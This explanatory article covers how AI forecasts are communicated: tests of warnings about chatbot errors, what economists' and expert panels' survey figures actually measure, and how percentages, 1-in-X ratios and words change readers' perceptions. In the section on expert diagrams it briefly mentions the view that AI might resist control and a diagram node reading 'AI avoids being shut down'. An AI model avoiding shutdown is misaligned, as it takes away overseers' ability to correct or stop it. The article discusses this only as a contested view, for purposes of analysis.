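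### Does it help to explain how AI goes wrong?

According to the mental-models approach, people make better use of a warning when they understand how the harm arises. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with warnings about AI chatbots that answer health questions. The researchers randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual small print, "AI can make mistakes". The other four first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. Two groups read about general risks and two about health risks. Within each pair, one group also got cards explaining why the errors happen, for instance that chatbots generate text by probability and have limited ability to trace their sources.

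All five groups then read the same five scripted conversations and rated their trust in AI for health information from 1 to 5. The average was 3.13 in the small-print group and 2.73 among those who had read cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did. Trust was also 0.21 standard deviations lower with the explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of about 0.5, so they could easily have missed a small one.

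The cards did not significantly change people's confidence about when to rely on AI, which averaged 3.85 among card readers and 3.97 in the small-print group. Cards raised confidence only among participants who already knew more about AI. This result came from one of 15 exploratory tests, but its p-value of 0.001 was low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

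The explanations may have had disappointing results because of how the researchers wrote them. They took the content from lists of risks compiled for specialists and kept much of the original wording to avoid slanting it, without first interviewing lay people to find out what needed explaining. Such interviews might have revealed reactions like those in the participants' written comments. After reading an example in which a chatbot referred to the user's age, one participant concluded that it was secretly collecting data. Another blamed the bad answers on the version of the chatbot, noting that they paid $20 a month for theirs.

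Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence but not whether people relied on AI at the right times, so lower trust may or may not be an improvement. Their results come from health advice and may not carry over to job forecasts. Explaining AI's errors could even mislead readers of those forecasts if they conclude that error-prone software can't threaten anyone's job. Employers may still adopt such software if checking its output costs less than doing the work by hand.

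### Cost, samples and a disputed diagram

The full method takes a lot of time and money, which may be one reason so few teams finish it. A communicator with a small budget could interview a dozen people and run a few think-aloud tests. That would probably catch the most common misreadings, but researchers have not compared the steps, so nobody knows how much is lost by skipping the rest. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff want scientific agencies to employ specialists for this work. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which built up a risk communication programme from 2003 but then disbanded its social science support staff.

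A follow-up survey makes up for a small interview sample only if the interviews covered enough kinds of people. Berg and colleagues' 15 participants had between 13 and 18 years of education, so the interviews may have missed beliefs common among people with less schooling. If a team interviews only graduates, its questionnaire might not fit anyone else.

The hardest part of the method to defend is the expert diagram, which serves as the standard for judging lay beliefs but may itself be incomplete or wrong. In Kenya, food safety experts wanted farmers to dip poultry carcasses in a disinfectant, and farmers refused. Interviews revealed that shoppers did not want to buy the treated meat because they feared the chemicals. The experts had left consumer demand out of their diagram, and Issues in Science and Technology uses the case to argue that interviews should correct the experts as well as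 the public.

Adding a factor that an audience has missed is easier than settling a dispute. In *The Limits of Science Communication?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a reader replying to that article doubted that conventional risk communication would be enough for contested issues such as climate change. With AI, the experts disagree too. Economists could probably accept every link in the call-centre chain and still argue about how much demand would grow, so a team can draw the arrows and mark their strength as unknown. Extinction risk is harder to diagram because some experts see AI as a tool and others see it as an agent that might resist control. Including "AI avoids being shut down" would favour the second view, so the team would have to draw two diagrams and tell the audience which experts accept each one.

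## What does a published AI forecast actually claim?

Before choosing how to present a forecast, a communicator has to know what the forecasters were estimating. Published forecasts often cover a narrower question than they seem to, and researchers sometimes misstate their own question. Readers then misunderstand the forecast even if a journalist presents the number clearly.

### Ten million Americans out of the workforce

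In spring 2026 HCAMag, a trade publication for human resources managers, covered Karger and colleagues' survey of economists under the headline *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The headline omits that the forecast is for 2050 and applies only in the survey's rapid-progress scenario, to which economists gave a 14% chance on average. The article includes both details but attributes the 14% to the median economist, who said 10%.

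The 10 million comes from a footnote by Karger and colleagues. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or seeking work to fall from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050. Part of that fall would happen anyway, largely because the population is ageing. To separate the two, the researchers used the forecast for the slow scenario, 59.2%, as a stand-in for a future in which AI displaces few workers:

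59.2% − 55.0% = 4.2 percentage points

4.2% of 270 million people aged 16 and over ≈ 11 million

They rounded this to 10 million because the method is rough. The full seven-point fall would be about 19 million people, so AI accounts for a little over half of it. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a summary that puts "roughly 10 million fewer jobs" in brackets straight after the 55%, so a reader would naturally take the 10 million to be the whole decline.

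"Jobs" is also slightly wrong, although Karger and colleagues use the word. Their measure includes people who are looking for work, so HCAMag's "out of the work force" is closer. In the same rapid scenario, the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking. An editor could therefore write either an alarming or a reassuring headline from the same economists' forecasts. "Push" is also a guess, since some people might stop working because they could afford to. The economists expected the median household to earn $100,000 a year in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast.

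The size of the loss depends heavily on what the forecast is compared with. The economists' overall forecast for labor force participation, which takes every scenario into account, was 58.3%. That is 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people, below the slow scenario. The US Congressional Budget Office expects participation to stay at about 62% until 2050. Compared with that projection, the rapid scenario would mean about 19 million fewer people in the labor force.

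The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their 80% interval for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. The low end is about 37 million people below the slow scenario's median, and the high end is above it.

Forecasts can assume very different things even when their scenarios sound alike. At the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled an "extreme" scenario in which US GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.3% a year to 2030 in a "rapid" scenario. The gap is likely due in part to how the scenarios treat adoption. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. The rapid scenario describes only what AI *can* do, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation or slow adoption might delay its use.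 A journalist who calls both scenarios "fast AI progress" will make the forecasts look more contradictory than they are.

### A 23% chance of what?

The survey for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average prediction for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%. The paper reported this predicted share of votes as a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match that scenario.

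Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, used an election to explain the difference between a predicted share and a probability. If a forecast predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90% rather than 55%, and the vote share alone isn't enough to work out which.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out how far apart the possible readings are. There are three:

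- How likely is rapid progress by 2030?
- How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The survey asked what share of the panel would choose rapid progress. A footnote in the report described the question this way, but the main text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time, mistakenly, if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is:

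(23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%

Her answer is 13 points higher than her belief. Even if the panel makes mistakes only 10% of the time in either direction, she should answer 28%. Mistakes push a low probability up because the panel can wrongly see rapid progress in the 77% of cases where there is none, but can miss it only in the 23% of cases where it occurs.

The question about shares is even odder. If she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, the probability-weighted average is again 36%, which she doesn't expect to see in either case. The panel's rule penalises the square of the error, so her best answer is that average. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely outcome.

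Few people taking a survey will work out what this question asks for, especially since it is three and a half pages long. One respondent, a superforecaster, said in an online comment that he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a share of votes, so nobody can tell from the 23% what the experts believed.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (the panel's initials), but an automatically generated summary in the comments still gives "only a 23% chance".

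Murphy and Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a panel vote would give the institute a definite result to score forecasts against. Karger added that some experts are stubborn. If an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his peers will say is more useful than his own verdict. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

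Scoring is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify reporting the answer as something else. titotal replied about Bob that a 50% answer could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. He accepted that the error affected only one of 18 questions. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and so one of those journalists were most likely to quote. He suggests asking experts for their own probability and then, separately, for their prediction about the panel.

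Karger and colleagues' later survey asked economists for the probability that an expert panel would most often choose each scenario. The answers are real probabilities, but they are about the panel's choice. An economist who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and who expects the panel to be right 95% of the time, should answer 14%. "Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance" is therefore a fair summary, though the figure may be slightly too high.

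Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can unload a dishwasher, which left no option for respondents who expected less. Murphy replied that the question asks for the best match, so "slow" includes anything slower. He also said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. A reader who sees "28% slow" could easily think it means that AI stalls, when the category also covers a good deal of progress.

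### Every task or every occupation

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the 69-year gap makes little sense, since machines that can do every task can do every bundle. Murphy argued in reply to Bouchard that people can reasonably dispute whether an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. A nurse's job, for example, might include taking responsibility for a patient, which researchers may not think of as a task. The phrase "every task" may also make people think of tests and puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them think of plumbers and judges. Neither explanation obviously accounts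 for a gap that large.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead author, earlier rounds had shown that answers were sensitive to wording, so the team kept asking the same thing in several ways. Wording mattered less for extinction risk, where three versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. The 5% figure is therefore more reliable than the 2047 estimate, at least as a description of what the surveyed researchers say when asked.

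A change in forecasts over time is easier to interpret when the survey wording stays the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI in this series of surveys moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, so wording cannot explain the shift. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

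The 2023 figures are out of date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a new round of panel questions, asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026, that used a more careful definition of artificial general intelligence. It now meant a commercial system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition combines tasks with occupations and leaves out physical work.

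The median expert's date was 2050, but that was a conditional forecast. Respondents first gave the probability that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median was 80%. They then gave a year on the assumption that this would happen. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%:

80% × 50% = 40%

To reach an overall 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the even-odds date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions. A headline reading "Experts expect human-level AI by 2050" would therefore give a date several years too early. The term "human-level" could also mislead readers, because a footnote to the same post defines the event as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical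 tasks.

### Why 47% of jobs was never a forecast of job losses

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. A statistical model fitted to those judgments identified the job features that went with a "no", such as a need for originality or persuasion, and used them to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of US workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

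Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do over perhaps a decade or two. They said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. Their estimate is an early measure of exposure, and a crude one, because they treated each occupation as a whole.

Later researchers looked at the tasks individual workers do. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn studied these using survey data in a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. People with the same job title often do different things, and many spend part of the day on work that was hard to automate, such as dealing with customers face to face. Taking this into account, Arntz and her colleagues estimated that 9% of US jobs were highly automatable. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used a similar method for the OECD in 2018 and estimated 14% across 32 countries.

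Those lower numbers came before chatbots that can write, code and talk to customers, so they are not a safe guide to today's exposure. In a study first released in 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. An editor can report either figure from the same study by choosing a different threshold.

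The score also depends on how the scoring treats tasks that need extra software. Karger and colleagues used a version that counts a task fully if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, and as half if that would need extra software. A job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three need only the chatbot and four need extra software, scores (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10, or 50%. If those four tasks counted fully, the job would score 70%.

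Karger and colleagues compared this measure with the economists' forecasts for 43 groups of occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's exposure and the share of economists who expected it to grow by 2030. The sample was small, and each economist ranked only ten groups, so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship.

Exposure may still matter for some workers. Karger and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations after generative AI spread. They also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found a similar fall that was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

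### The facts a number needs beside it

To interpret a forecast, a reader needs to know what event it describes, by what date and under what condition, as well as who answered and what they were asked.

| Published figure | Event | Date | Condition | Who answered | What the question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Fewer people working or seeking work | 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030, compared with slow | Economists | Participation rate in each scenario |
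| 23% | Panelists choosing "rapid" | End of 2030 | None | Expert panel | Share of panelists |
| 2047 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | AI researchers | Tasks, not occupations |
| 2050 | Most panelists agree that general AI exists | 50% chance by 2050 | They agree before 2100 (80% chance) | Expert panel | Non-physical work only |
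| 47% | Occupations that computers could take over | Perhaps a decade or two | None | Two researchers' model, trained on expert judgments | Technical feasibility |

A description of who answered a survey should also say when they answered, because AI forecasts go out of date quickly. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made most of the year's expected progress in under three weeks.

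A more accurate version of HCAMag's headline claim would read, "If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, which economists surveyed in 2025–26 gave a 14% chance, about 10 million fewer Americans would be working or seeking work in 2050 than if AI progressed slowly." That is too long for a headline, so an editor with room for only one or two of these facts should probably keep the condition and the date, as in "Rapid AI progress could cut US workforce by 10 million by 2050", and put the 14% in the first sentence of the article.

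## Should a probability be given as a percentage, as odds or in words?

An editor reporting the economists' estimate of a 14% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 could write "14%", "14 in 100", "about 1 in 7" or "unlikely". These expressions mean roughly the same thing, but readers respond to them differently. Most of the research on this comes from medicine, where doctors have to tell patients about the chances of disease and side effects.

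Experiments on number formats measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is understanding, which means that readers can remember a probability or tell which of two is larger. The second is feeling at risk, which means that the chance seems large or worries them. The third is a decision based on the probability, such as refusing a drug or, with AI, dropping out of a law degree. A format that worries people more may not improve their understanding, and may even make it worse.

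The Making Numbers Meaningful review covers 316 articles on health probabilities published up to 2020. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) examined 218 findings about understanding from 99 articles. They judged most of the evidence weak or insufficient because the experiments were too different to combine. In *Part 2*, they reported 466 findings from 161 articles, most about how large or worrying a chance seemed. Only 67 concerned behaviour or intentions, and most of those relied on what people said they did or would do. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) concluded that no single format is best and that some formats serve particular purposes better than others.

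### Percentages and "in 100"

People judge a chance to be about the same size whether they read 10% or 10 in 100. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong, since none of the five clean comparisons they found showed a significant difference. But *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), which reports newer experiments, found that in three of four made-up cases, people who read frequencies thought side effects were more likely than people who read percentages did. Neither format is clearly easier to remember.

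In one large experiment in the review, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall got worse with each extra decimal place, up to three. In another experiment, extra digits made a chance seem larger. Decimals would make the economists' figure harder to remember. They would also suggest a precision that the forecast doesn't have, since it is an average of rough judgments.

People can also understand a percentage but not what it refers to. In a survey published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people gave the forecasters' meaning, that it rains on 30% of the days with such a forecast. In the European cities, the most common interpretation was that it would rain 30% of the time tomorrow, followed by rain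 over 30% of the area.

Readers could similarly misread "a 14% chance of rapid AI progress" to mean that AI will transform 14% of industries, or that 14% of economists expect rapid progress. Even the Forecasting Research Institute once reported a predicted share of panelists as a probability. Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommended saying what the percentage refers to. Forecasters could do this for AI by writing, for example, "a 14% chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030".

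### Why "1 in 7" can seem larger than 14%

The 1-in-X format keeps the first number at one and changes the second, as in 1 in 7 or 1 in 10,000. In seven experiments reported in *The 1-in-X effect on the subjective assessment of medical probabilities* (Pighin and others, 2011), people thought "1 in 200" was a bigger chance than "5 in 1,000", although the two are equal. Health professionals like the format, however, according to *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2018).

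The effect of the 1-in-X format was smaller when other researchers tried to repeat it. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, and three found no statistically significant effect. They then combined their results with the earlier ones, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. Overall, the 1-in-X format raised the perceived chance by 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54). If you picked one reader of each format at random, the 1-in-X reader would rate the chance higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

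Three failures out of five is about what one would expect if the effect is real but modest. The 11 comparisons averaged only about 100 people each, and an experiment of that size would detect an effect of 0.42 only a little more than half the time. Ancker and colleagues later counted 16 findings that showed the effect and six that did not. In Sirota and colleagues' data, being good with numbers did not protect people from it.

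*1-in-X bias*, a set of five experiments with 975 adults, found that the 1-in-X format made people overestimate health risks. The experiments measured how accurate people's judgments were, because "1 in 200" might seem larger than "5 in 1,000" only because the second seems too small. The direction of the error may depend on the size of the chance, since people in *From numerical to empathy* (2025) overestimated small probabilities in this format and underestimated large ones.

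The format also affects decisions. Sirota and Juanchich's *Ratio format shapes health decisions* reports three experiments with 1,912 people. More participants said they would cancel a trip when the chance of catching a disease was written as "1 in 13" than when it was written as "10 in 130". The odds of choosing to cancel were 1.32 times as high with the 1-in-X format. If half the people would cancel after reading "10 in 130", about 57% would cancel after reading "1 in 13".

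Those trips were imaginary. For *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) used real money, though not much of it. They gave 1,039 people £1 each and offered a choice between a certain loss of 5p and a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. The expected loss was the same:

5% × £1 = 5p

Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance of losing was "1 in 20" than when it was "5 in 100". The effect persisted when the certain loss rose to 6p, which made the lottery the better bet, but disappeared at 7p. So the format seems to matter more when the options are close in value than when one is clearly better.

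Nobody has fully explained the 1-in-X effect. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) reports ten experiments that tested possible explanations. People found "1 in 50" easier to picture than "20 in 1,000", but "3 in 50" was no easier to picture than "60 in 1,000", so something about the single person seems to matter. Empathy for that person did not explain the effect. Savadori and Pighin favour the explanation that the format makes examples easier to think of, but telling people to visualise a group, or naming a familiar disease instead of an obscure one, did not change the effect.

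The main drawback of the 1-in-X format for understanding is that a larger number means a smaller chance. Two of the best experiments that Ancker and colleagues reviewed found that people were worse at picking the larger of two chances in this format than when both had the same denominator, though another good experiment found no difference. The problem could easily arise with extinction forecasts. In the study that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, the two sides ended at 20% and 0.12%. The size of that gap is hard to see in "1 in 5" and "1 in 833" but obvious in "2,000 in 10,000" and "12 in 10,000".

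### What "unlikely" means to a reader

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives fixed meanings to the words it uses for probabilities. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, and "unlikely" means 33% or less. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested these terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. People consistently interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When each term had its number beside it, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their interpretations were closer to the official meanings and they distinguished the terms better.

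On the European Commission's scale for drug leaflets, a side effect is "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and "very common" if it affects more. A 14% chance is therefore "very common" for a side effect but "unlikely" for a change in the climate. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that people who read about side effects in words overestimated their chance of getting them. Words also affected people's intentions, such as whether to take the drug, more than numbers did in eight of the ten findings that Ancker and colleagues considered.

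Experts misread words as well. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, US military planners privately put the chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the planners wrote in their report to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

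Words also lose information even when readers agree on what they mean. When Friedman and colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of numerical forecasts of political events to the few levels that words allow, the forecasts became less accurate. But numbers can also raise doubts. When Barack Obama's advisers gave him estimates from 35% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a particular house in Pakistan, he wondered whether the percentages were disguising uncertainty. Replacing them all with "probably" would have hidden the advisers' disagreement as well.

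*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the opposite. For example, "rapid AI progress is unlikely" can sound like advice not to prepare for it, while "there is some chance of rapid AI progress" can sound like advice to prepare, even though both could describe a 14% probability. A communicator who wants people to make up their own minds therefore has a reason to include the number.

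### 5% or 1 in 15 million?

One result about AI comes from asking people for a probability instead of giving them one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 0.38%, and the experts' were 6% and 3%.

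In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten examples of probabilities. They included 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning at some point in one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. People then had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The percentage answers were higher by these factors:

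All causes: 5% × 15,000,000 = 750,000

AI: 2% × 30,000,000 = 600,000

The institute changed both the format of the answer and the examples at once, so nobody can tell which caused the drop. Percentages probably pushed the estimates up. People tend to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is far too high for someone who means "almost certainly not". The answer scale in the side-effect experiments also accepted only whole percentages, so when a side effect had a 0.1% or 0.01% chance, the closest answer anyone could give was 0%.

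The examples probably pushed the estimates down. Someone who has just read about lightning and thinks that extinction is less likely must write a number above 300,000. But the format itself also seems to matter. In three other experiments on rare hazards, people gave very different estimates when answering as "1 in x" than when answering as "x in 100,000", and seeing the chances of other events did not reduce the difference.

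The format in which people answer can change the number they attach to a word. For *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, researchers in Scotland asked people who use avalanche warnings to put a number on "likely". Among those who answered with a frequency, 54% gave a chance of 50% or less, compared with 18% of those who answered with a percentage.

Researchers would need four groups to find out what caused the drop in the extinction estimates. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as 1 in X. In each pair, one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see everyday ones, such as rolling a five with a die. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, which sets out the institute's plans for its next tournament, included finding and validating better ways to ask for low probabilities. Results do not seem to have appeared yet.

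This result differs from the 1-in-X effect, in which people who read a chance as 1 in X tend to think it is somewhat larger. Here, people who had to write a chance in that form gave a vastly smaller one. The most likely explanation is that most of the graduates had no number in mind. They may have thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and used cues in the question to choose a figure. In a 2023 YouGov poll that used words instead of numbers, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, though that question had no deadline.

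It would be wrong, then, to report either 2% or 1 in 30 million as what the public believes. Experts' estimates may also depend on the format, although probably less, since many experts have thought about the question before. Four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either side's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). But an expert can firmly believe that the risk is small and still be unsure whether "small" means 1% or 1 in 50,000. The survey of AI researchers cannot show whether the format affects experts' estimates, because all three wordings of its extinction question asked for a percentage.

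### 14 in 100 of what?

When a doctor tells a patient that 14 in 100 women like her will develop a disease within ten years, researchers could find and count such a group of women. "A 14 in 100 chance of rapid AI progress by 2030" doesn't refer to such a group, because 2030 will happen only once. Readers may wrongly assume that the 100 are economists or jobs.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that one-off events could have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) contrast this view with the argument that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on the chosen reference class, or group of similar cases. Even the patient belongs to several groups, and her chance might be 14 in 100 among women of her age but 25 in 100 among those who also have a family history of the disease. Doctors can usually agree on which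 group is most useful, but AI forecasters cannot, because one might compare AI with electricity, another with earlier bursts of AI progress, and a third with past predictions by technology companies.

The best substitute for a group of similar events is a group of forecasts. If the forecasters are well calibrated, a communicator could write, "When these forecasters give something a 14% chance, it happens about one time in seven." This requires a track record, which the economists did not have for forecasts like these. The superforecasters had a track record, and they gave rapid progress almost the same probability, 13% on average. But their record comes from questions with much shorter deadlines, so it supports the 13% only weakly.

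Comparing the 14% chance of rapid progress with the slightly higher chance of rolling a six with a die, about 17%, can help readers grasp its size. But the comparison could also mislead them, because everybody agrees on the odds of a die, while the economists' individual estimates varied widely. Asking readers to imagine 100 possible futures, 14 of them with rapid progress, keeps them from mistaking the 14% for a share of economists or jobs. However, nobody can count possible futures, so imagining them adds no evidence for the number.

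### One forecast in every format

| Wording | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "A 14% chance" | Short, and easy to compare with other forecasts | Readers may think it is 14% of jobs, industries or experts |
| "A 14 in 100 chance" | Seems about as large as 14%, and can share a denominator with other forecasts | Readers may look for a hundred real cases |
| "About a 1 in 7 chance" | Easy to picture | May seem larger than 14%, and is hard to compare with 1 in 5 or 1 in 12 |
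| "Odds of 6 to 1 against" | Familiar to people who bet | Others may confuse it with 1 in 6 |
| "Unlikely" | Readable, and shows which way the forecast leans | Could mean anything from 1% to 40%, and may sound like advice to ignore it |
| "Unlikely (14%)" | The number limits what the word can mean | Longer, and the word may still sound like advice |
| "An 86% chance that it won't happen" | Shows the likelier outcome | Makes the chance of rapid progress seem smaller |

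For a single forecast of this size, it is probably best to give both the word and the percentage, as in "Economists surveyed in 2025–26 thought it unlikely, a 14% chance, that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030." The strongest support is Budescu and colleagues' finding that numbers bring people's reading of a word closer to its intended meaning. There is less evidence on adding a word to a number. In one experiment it helped people answer questions about the probability, but researchers disagree about whether it changes how large the chance seems.

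The 86% version, which gives the chance that rapid progress won't happen, needs the most care. In Ancker and colleagues' review, people generally thought a harm less likely when they read the probability of avoiding it, though about half the experiments found no difference. The wording also doesn't show that the 86% includes the moderate scenario, in which AI still improves a great deal. A reader who hears that rapid progress probably won't happen could easily conclude that AI won't improve much.

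## How can a range of dates or outcomes be shown?

"A 14% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030" covers one event and one date. An AI timeline gives a chance for every year, yet journalists usually print only one of those years. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that a certain AI ability will arrive:

| Year | Chance it arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
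| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 15% | 23% |
| 2029 | 10% | 33% |
| 2030 | 7% | 40% |
| 2031 | 5% | 45% |
| 2032 | 3% | 48% |
| 2033 | 3% | 51% |
| 2034 | 2% | 53% |
| 2035 | 2% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

The most likely single year is 2028. The median is 2033, the first year by which the ability is more likely than not to have arrived. The right-hand column gives the cumulative probability, the running total of the yearly chances.

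An editor could accurately write "AI most likely to arrive in 2028", "Better than even odds by 2033" or "45% chance that AI won't arrive by 2035". The first headline is the most misleading, because the forecaster gives 2028 only a 15% chance. AI timelines are often lopsided in this way, since an ability can't arrive before today but might take decades. The most likely year then tends to come before the median. The forecast has no average year, because it includes some chance that the ability never arrives.

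### Two ways to ask for a date

A survey can ask "What is the chance by 2035?" or "By what year is there a 50% chance?" Both questions are about the same running total. The forecaster above would answer 55% to the first and 2033 to the second. Most survey respondents haven't worked out a table like this, and which question they are asked affects their answers.

Grace and colleagues gave half of the AI researchers they surveyed fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years. The fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years after 2023, in 2040, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years after, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight.

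The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the gap comes from the wording rather than from who answered. The same pattern appeared in earlier rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put both kinds of question to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when AI would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. The median answers were:

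| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Members of the public who were given a year and asked for a probability put the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100 at 60%, while those who were given a probability and asked for a year said the chance would reach 90% by 2075. One reason may be that the second group could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that can't give more than a 75% chance by any year, so no year would fit a 90% chance.

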